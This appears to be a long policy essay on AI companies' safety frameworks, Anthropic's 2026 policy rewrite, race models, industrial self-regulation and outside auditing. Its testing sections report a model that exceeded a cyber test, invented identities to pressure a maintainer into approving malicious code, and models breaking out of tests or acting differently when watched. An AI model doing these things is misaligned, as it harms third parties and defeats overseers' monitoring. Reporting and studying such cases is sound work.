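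The same revision reduced OpenAI's four risk scores to two, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI now formally tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, so they no longer triggered fixed requirements.

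Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all developers adopt them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what other developers did. Meta's framework, published the same month, didn't need a separate clause about other developers because its "uniquely enable" test already takes rivals' models into account.

### How marginal risk can lower everyone's standards

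The reasoning behind these clauses is often sound for a single decision. If an equally capable model is already on sale without safeguards, a company that withholds its own will stop few attackers.

When every company uses this reasoning, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose that existing tools give an attacker a 1 per cent chance of success, and that each new model raises that chance by a tenth over whatever is already available. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Yet after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 per cent, and no company has had to decide whether that is acceptable. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, would have shown the rise.

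Marginal risk is also a poor guide to some dangers. A second model that might escape human control adds to the danger from the first, and a second set of poorly protected weights gives thieves another target. Companies also know much less about their rivals' safeguards than about their own, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to assume its rivals' safeguards are weak.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

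Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | No training or release of dangerous models | Delay only in certain cases that depend on rivals |
| Less careful rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts lower and adds safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
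| Protection of weights against governments | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Duty at that threshold | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | A list of safety projects, with public reports on them |
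| General reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap |

Anthropic must still delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must match their protections before it proceeds. Neither rule covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that people worried about AI races fear most. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

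The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two are nearly the same for weapons that amateurs could make, where Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and expects them to meet its own recommendation. They differ much more for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI show that neither a state-backed team nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model, but it writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally.

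Anthropic moved Security Level 4, a standard from a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, into the recommendations. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against theft of the weights by state-level attackers. To show how hard such requirements are to meet, Anthropic cites RAND's view that the next level up, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible". That is good evidence against promising Level 5, but it does not show that Level 4 is out of reach.

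Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories and stopped mentioning cyber operations, which it had been assessing although they were not a formal category. It gave no reason for either change. Less than six months later, OpenAI was slowing work on its strongest model because of what it might do in a cyberattack.

In exchange, Anthropic offered more openness. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, several of which the company has met. By April it had launched its planned security research projects. On 6 October it met a goal set for 1 January 2027, to build an automated system that finds ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic made the comparison itself, using its safeguards against biological weapons.

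Anthropic's risk reports have exposed it to criticism, as they should. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page second report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic would have been unlikely to volunteer if it were trying only to look safe.

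### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic had amended the new policy four times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that doubling the rate of progress referred to progress in AI itself, which is harder to double than researchers' productivity. It also stated that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to whether a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop them.

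Version 3.4, effective 8 July, is more mixed. Anthropic must now disclose when it has redacted a report, but it has to show the full version to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also narrowed the AI research threshold. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was steady or slowing. It argues that the threshold should detect AI progress that feeds on itself, and that a steady pace gives little sign of this.

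### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). But in June the company called for a verifiable pause by several leading laboratories, with agreed rules for starting and ending it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

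The argument is strongest if Anthropic does more good than harm by staying at the frontier. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks the company's record justifies its strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice, and that the second doesn't make up for the first if even the best practice is "woefully inadequate".

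Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second reason, which Williams and Freund summarise. If crossing a threshold triggers a pause or very burdensome safeguards, a company has an incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed it. The public then gets a falsely reassuring picture. It is easier for a company to be candid when the consequences are less burdensome.

Events just before the rewrite fit this explanation, but they also fit a less charitable one. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published its hesitant judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower of its two AI research thresholds. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. If Karnofsky is right, a company in that position would be likely to find the judgement difficult. A critic would say that Anthropic raised the threshold because its models were getting close to it.

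The company also cited practical reasons, saying that its uncertain test results had done little to persuade governments or competitors to act and that American politics had turned towards growth and competitiveness. It said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

### The objections

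Critics' most damaging complaint is more about the original promise than the new policy. Anthropic had called its policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause commitment as binding despite the footnote, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The strong promise helped the company's reputation and perhaps its recruitment, while the footnote left it a way out that few people noticed.

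The competition was not a surprise either. Researchers had been modelling AI races for a decade, and Wasil had raised the problem in 2023. Anthropic had also promised that year to arrange its finances so it could afford to pause. It can fairly reply that it had expected more help from governments by 2026. But when it gave up the promise, it conceded that the situation it fears, having to stop while careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen".

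Dropping one commitment makes the next less credible. If Anthropic abandons a promise when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders have less reason to rely on the roadmap or on its remaining rules about delay, which are already weaker. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now cite its example to weaken their own, without adding the reports that Anthropic introduced in return.

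Williams and Freund shared many of these worries, and their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", but they became more positive after studying it closely. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they felt less had been lost than first appeared. They also saw that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard, and that the risk reports covered some models used only internally, which can be dangerous even before release.

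They gave the most weight to a comparison of Anthropic's three options, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They judged the last option best, because a company that planned to rely on the clause would be tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also argued that if competition is the real obstacle, the company should push harder for regulation.

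Their conclusion is reasonable if the old promise was already empty, but less persuasive if it influenced decisions inside the company. Anthropic says its old policy did so when it pushed staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic's AI research threshold could be met in either of two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain. The second test is also met if the company expects such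 a doubling.

In August Anthropic reported publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. The private version of the report was less definite and less reassuring, even though both were written under a policy designed to make candour easier. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as quoted in Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

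METR also spent eleven weeks examining the company's research and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

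Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. On 2 November, it amended the prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies selling shares have a legal duty not to mislead investors, so securities law may have prompted the statement as much as the safety policy did.

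Outsiders could not check Anthropic's expectation that future models would accelerate AI R&D. The company did not specify which models, how much acceleration or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions included forecasts for future models.

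At the threshold, the policy commits Anthropic to complete ambitious research on security and to keep central records of all critical AI development. AI systems must search these records for threats from staff or from other AI systems. Anthropic must also assess Claude's behaviour systematically, make its internal red-teaming better than its bug bounty, and publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. Much of this was already under way or, like the red-teaming goal, at least partly done. The policy gives no deadline for the rest, and the next risk report was not due until February 2027.

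Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence of a lasting lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were safer than it was. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of progress would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3. If they weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to stop or publicly rely on its escape clause.

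Anthropic immediately responded that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its incentives were plain from its original prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to rivals without it.

On 30 November Amodei announced two voluntary steps. First, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after it is trained. This is a modest step, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 14 days was so inadequate it left him nearly speechless.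 Second, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This delay is a real sacrifice that the policy did not require.

*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it did not plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changes to the policy to preserve human control. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

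## When does self-regulation survive competition?

Self-regulation can survive competition when companies lose more than they gain by breaking the rules and well-informed outsiders can tell who has broken them. In a mathematical model of an AI race, promises alone often fail, but penalties could make them work. American nuclear utilities have had such a system since 1979, with peer inspections, insurance costs that depend on the results, and a regulator that can order a shutdown. The AI industry in 2026 looks more like the chemical industry, which relied for years on gentle pressure and whose members cut pollution no faster than other firms.

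### A race between two developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had shown why closely matched rivals neglect safety. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues asked whether promises could help. The Future of Life Institute partly funded their work.

In their model, two developers compete for a large prize, such as dominance of a market. Each works either safely or unsafely throughout. Unsafe work is *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it ends in a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and if they finish together, they share it. The model also includes running costs and income along the way, but the prize is so large that these hardly matter.

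The table gives a developer's average winnings per round of work, where 1 is what a safe developer would earn if it took the whole prize.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer works unsafely | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 > *s*(1 − *p*)/2, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

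Whether developers will actually work safely depends on how they choose. Han and colleagues assume that they tend to copy whoever is earning more. Safe work then prevails only if it earns more on average than unsafe work against a rival that is equally likely to do either. Adding up each row of the table shows that this requires 1/2 > 3*s*(1 − *p*)/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (*s* = 1.5), the two boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk of disaster lies between them, both developers would earn more if both worked safely, yet they drift toward unsafe work. At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe developers earn 0.5 each, and two unsafe ones earn 0.3 each. But a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 0.6, and the rival earns nothing.

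The payoffs also imply that the reason for the drift changes at a risk of about 0.67. Below that, a developer gains by cutting corners against a safe rival, so a promise needs a penalty for breaking it. Above it, each developer would choose safety if it were sure the other would too, so a promise that the rival believes would be enough. At a risk of 0.7, for example, cutting corners against a safe rival earns 0.45, less than the 0.5 from staying safe.

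Even if unsafe work is only 1 per cent faster, developers in the model drift away from safety when the risk is between about 1 and 67 per cent, because the faster team takes everything. Real AI companies share a market, so the model probably overstates the pressure on them, unless a small lead at some point becomes decisive.

The model is too optimistic in that it counts only the developers' own winnings. By that measure, faster innovation is worth a 30 per cent chance of disaster at *s* = 1.5. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, safety would be better for everyone taken together at any risk above about 3 per cent, but the developers would still tend to abandon it at any risk up to 78 per cent.

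### What a promise with a penalty changes

Han and colleagues then let developers offer, before the race, to work safely. An agreement holds only if both developers accept. A developer that refuses may take risks openly without punishment. If a developer agrees and then cheats, either its rival or an institution outside the race slows it down as a penalty. A rival that imposes the penalty also loses some speed.

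They simulated a population of 100 developers meeting in pairs. When the risk was low, developers that openly took risks prevailed. In the lower part of the range of risk where safety had previously broken down, developers that made agreements, kept them and punished those that broke them came to dominate. At higher risks, most developers worked safely without needing an agreement.

Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had promised to be safe, worked less well. Penalties that were harsh and easy to impose suppressed risk-taking even where it was beneficial in the model, and inefficient penalties left a lot of unsafe work where safety was needed.

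In the model, developers that refuse to commit to safety gain no advantage over those that punish cheats, because the punishers also work unsafely when a rival will not commit. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote similar escape clauses into their frameworks in case a rival was less careful. Such a clause protects honest developers in the model, where developers also face a penalty if they accept the agreement and break it, but the companies adopted the clause without that penalty.

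The penalty also has to be severe. With *s* = 1.5, the main penalty that Han and colleagues tested slows a cheat to half the speed of a safe developer. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher by the same amount, some developers that made false promises survived. A weaker penalty from an institution also improved safety less.

This result may not fully carry over to AI companies. In the model, developers interact in pairs. Han and colleagues expect broadly the same result with more developers, but they left agreements among many developers to future work. They also assume that a developer can see when its partner has cheated, which AI companies often can't.

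The model's treatment of risk is a bigger problem. Voluntary agreements are attractive partly because a regulator does not need to know how dangerous the technology is, but the developers in the model learn from winnings that reflect the true risk. If disasters are rare, a careless company just looks fast until one happens, and its rivals may copy it.

Finally, most AI pledges carry no penalty. A company cannot slow down a rival that breaks its word, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can jointly punish one another.

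### Responsible Care: a velvet glove

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful firms suffered. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required every member to take part.

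The programme specified which procedures companies should have but did not set targets for cutting pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but by the late 1990s it had never done so. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

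In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the management scholars King and Lenox (2000) tested whether this worked. They used official data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the level expected for its size and industry. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

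In King and Lenox's main comparison, members of Responsible Care made slower progress on pollution than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that second test had limited data because it relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

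Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave such firms cover, because outsiders could not easily tell a company that followed the codes from one that had only signed them. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

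Responsible Care may have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that taking part reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69 per cent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents. A plausible explanation for the better record on accidents is that an explosion destroys a company's own property, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Self-regulation is easier when companies also benefit from what they have to do.

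From 2005 the association made members obtain certification from outside auditors rather than rely on assessing themselves. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. The auditors checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it polluted, so a company could pass without reducing its pollution.

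The programme did achieve one of its aims. Before it began, an accident at one chemical company had lowered the share prices of others with similar operations. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that these losses became much smaller afterwards and that the programme was a success "from a financial perspective". But fear of a rival's accident was one of the main reasons for companies to police each other, so a programme that calms investors without reducing the danger can weaken the pressure that led companies to set it up.

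Neil Gunningham argued in his study for the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* that the willing majority may keep to a code only if somebody enforces it against the minority who would otherwise take advantage of them.

### INPO: peers, insurers and a regulator

The outcome was different after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A presidential commission said meeting the government's minimum requirements was not enough and urged the industry to police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. In the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of the institute, recalls that one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, drove the effort and that utilities faced an ultimatum to join.

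INPO sends teams to inspect every plant, including experienced staff from other utilities. Around 2011 it visited each site every two years, and an inspection lasted five to six weeks, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The teams give each plant a grade. INPO has no legal authority, but a bad grade has consequences:

- Other utilities' chief executives learn of it and put pressure on the one responsible.
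- The utility's insurance premiums may rise. The GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that INPO gave its evaluations to an insurer that the utilities themselves had sponsored.
- INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, say that its pressure can lead to changes of leadership and even to a shutdown.

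The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to license plants, fine companies and carry out its own inspections. King and Lenox borrow the scholar Joseph Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

INPO keeps its reports from the public. Its officials told the GAO that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. One drawback was that, about a dozen times in two years, the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. But other utilities and an insurer received the reports, and the NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read them, so INPO's inspectors were not the only people who knew about a problem.

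In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits self-regulation with much of the transformation in nuclear safety after 1979. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho, a reporter for E&E News, that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is strong testimony, but nobody can test it by comparing members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. That makes it hard to separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC or of the lessons everybody drew from the 1979 accident.

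Ellis doubted that other industries could copy INPO. American nuclear utilities were mostly regional and competed little. They ran nearly identical technology and had few commercial secrets. In the model's terms, a utility that cut corners could not win the whole prize, because its neighbour's customers could not switch to it.

New companies are now testing that explanation. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026).

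Self-regulation failed in a different way in offshore oil. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the industry's safety standards and also lobbied for it. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, set up after the 2010 disaster, that these standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The government had based its own rules on those standards. INPO, by contrast, does not act as the nuclear industry's advocate.

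### How the AI industry compares

These cases suggest six conditions for effective self-regulation. They come from a handful of industries, so they are a checklist more than a law.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | AI industry, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Careless companies cannot easily take their rivals' business | No | Largely | No |
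| Companies cannot easily stay outside | No | Yes, until the recent start-ups | No |
| Informed outsiders regularly inspect results | No | Yes | At some companies, by invitation |
| Poor performers pay a price | Rarely | Yes | Mostly through publicity |
| A regulator can step in | Not to enforce the codes | Yes | In part |

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry. Three Mile Island kept American nuclear power from expanding for more than three decades. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 had no comparable effect on AI. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's pause by pointing to its own guardrails. A company has less reason to help a rival improve if it can present the rival's accident as a reason to buy its own product.

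AI companies are furthest from meeting the condition on competition. They sell similar products to the same customers and guard their methods closely. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment, whereas INPO's members inspect one another's nuclear plants. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, careless developers would set the pace. That accurately describes the trap in the model, but the model's way out is an agreement with penalties, not a weaker promise. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable pause by several laboratories, which is closer to such an agreement than its own policy is.

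Developers can also stay outside any scheme. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments still had no safety framework in December 2025, and nobody penalised them for it. An American body might be able to pressure American companies, as INPO did, but it would have much less influence over Chinese ones.

Inspection has improved, but METR could examine Anthropic's research, and outsiders could investigate OpenAI's July breach, only because the companies let them in. INPO inspects every plant on a regular schedule, whether or not the plant's managers want it to.

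What inspectors look at matters as much as who they are. Six AI companies promised the White House audits, but if the auditors check only that a company followed its own procedures, they may change as little as the chemical industry's certifiers did under Responsible Care. The auditors would also need to examine results, such as whether safeguards stop determined attackers and whether monitoring covers every risky test. This is harder than inspecting a reactor, because experts still disagree about how to measure some of the dangers.

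Insurance could supply part of the missing penalty. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally owned jointly by the few leading developers. Each would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety, much as nuclear utilities have in one another's. Trout does not expect this to happen without a legal requirement. Ordinary insurers may underprice risks to win customers, and a company with generous cover has less reason to be careful.

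In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists impartial checks, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, among the things that make self-regulation programmes work. AI companies face some of both. But the new laws on frontier AI largely let companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets minimum requirements and keeps inspectors at nuclear plants.

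If the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning can punish its members, it will meet one of the conditions that Responsible Care did not. INPO's early years suggest that such a body would still have to build its authority after it was founded. According to the slides published by CSIS, some utilities challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained more authority only after senior executives reviewed how it worked.

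## Who outside the companies checks their promises?

Watchdog groups, government institutes and non-profit testers all check AI companies' promises, but none of them can stop a company from releasing a model. Anyone can grade a published policy, but outsiders need the company's consent to test an unreleased model or read internal evidence. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic gave six employees of the non-profit METR access much like that of its own staff.

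### Watchdogs that read the public record

AI Lab Watch, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started in 2024, scored the leading developers on their safety practices. The Midas Project, which noticed xAI's missed deadline in 2025, compares what companies promised in Seoul with what they have published and watches for changes to their policies.

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute collects public documents, sends the companies a questionnaire and passes the results to a panel of outside experts, who grade each company from A to F in six areas, from present harms to plans for controlling superhuman AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C plus. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D minus. No company got higher than a D for its plans to avoid an existential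 catastrophe.

The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and its grades depend on its experts' views of good practice. As with the academic scoring studies, a company can also improve its result by publishing more. But outside groups can produce scorecards without anyone's permission, and no company can redact them. The public record is often enough to check whether a company kept a promise to publish a document or act by a certain date.

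### Testing before release

By April 2024, three of the four main developers had reportedly not yet given Britain's institute the early access to models that they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind had come closest, allowing some tests of its Gemini models. The agreement was not legally binding and left the details for later, so the institute had little basis for demanding access.

The American institute got firmer terms in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it major new models before and after release. The two governments' institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made further agreements in May 2026.

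On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had called off signing an earlier version in May because he feared it would make America lose its lead over China. Officials had started planning the order after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which appeared to be very good at finding security flaws in software.

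The thirty days the government asked for is much longer than the week in which OpenAI tested GPT-4o, though some in the industry had expected it to ask for more. But participation is voluntary, so a company that expects an awkward result can decline. The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but thought the order was too vague about how the director of the National Security Agency would choose which models to examine. He worried that an administration could use that discretion against a company it was in a dispute with, such as Anthropic.

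Non-profits test models too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models' ability to act on their own, published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested after release without their makers' involvement. The developers that cooperate most therefore receive the most scrutiny, which gives the others little reason to cooperate.

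Outside testers receive varying kinds of access. For tests of hacking ability, a developer may supply a model without its usual safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in this way in 2026. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the internet connection on, which was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute found no evidence of real-world harm and no longer leaves the connection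 on by default.

This case shows how useful outside testing can be, because a government body found serious misbehaviour in a leading model and published what it found. It also shows that outside testers can make the same mistakes as companies. The institute had connected a capable model with weakened safeguards to the open internet a few months before, or around the same time as, OpenAI's models broke out of their tests.

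A test just before release also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. A model that staff already use might sabotage its successor long before any customer sees it. Much of the risk also depends on things a tester with access only to the model cannot examine, such as whether the company monitors every use and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model may behave better when it can tell that somebody is testing it.

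### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outsider needs the company's own records to assess those dangers. METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments in October 2025. For the first review, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

Early in 2026, METR tried something similar with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside a company could start running outside the company's control. In March, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Such an exercise checks whether a safeguard works, while a document review mostly checks whether the company has described it convincingly.

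METR rejected Anthropic's first case on automated research in May. One reason was a survey about the use of the company's models, which METR (2026) thought was too small, too coarse and too dependent on how the questions were framed to reveal much about the overall risk.

The October review dealt with the next risk report, issued in August, and with models that might act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that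 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that the public version left out also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That is a much less comfortable finding than "low risk". If weak models are the main protection, the protection disappears as models improve.

METR had far more information for the November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on computing power, headcount, and how much Anthropic's staff used AI. Brinsa notes that they neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although the access was better than METR had expected.

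METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the public version of Anthropic's August report had understated the speed of progress. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In Anthropic's defence, the company had thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

Readers can't settle this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast its methods were improving and details of what was slowing research down. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, but it wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help other laboratories go faster.

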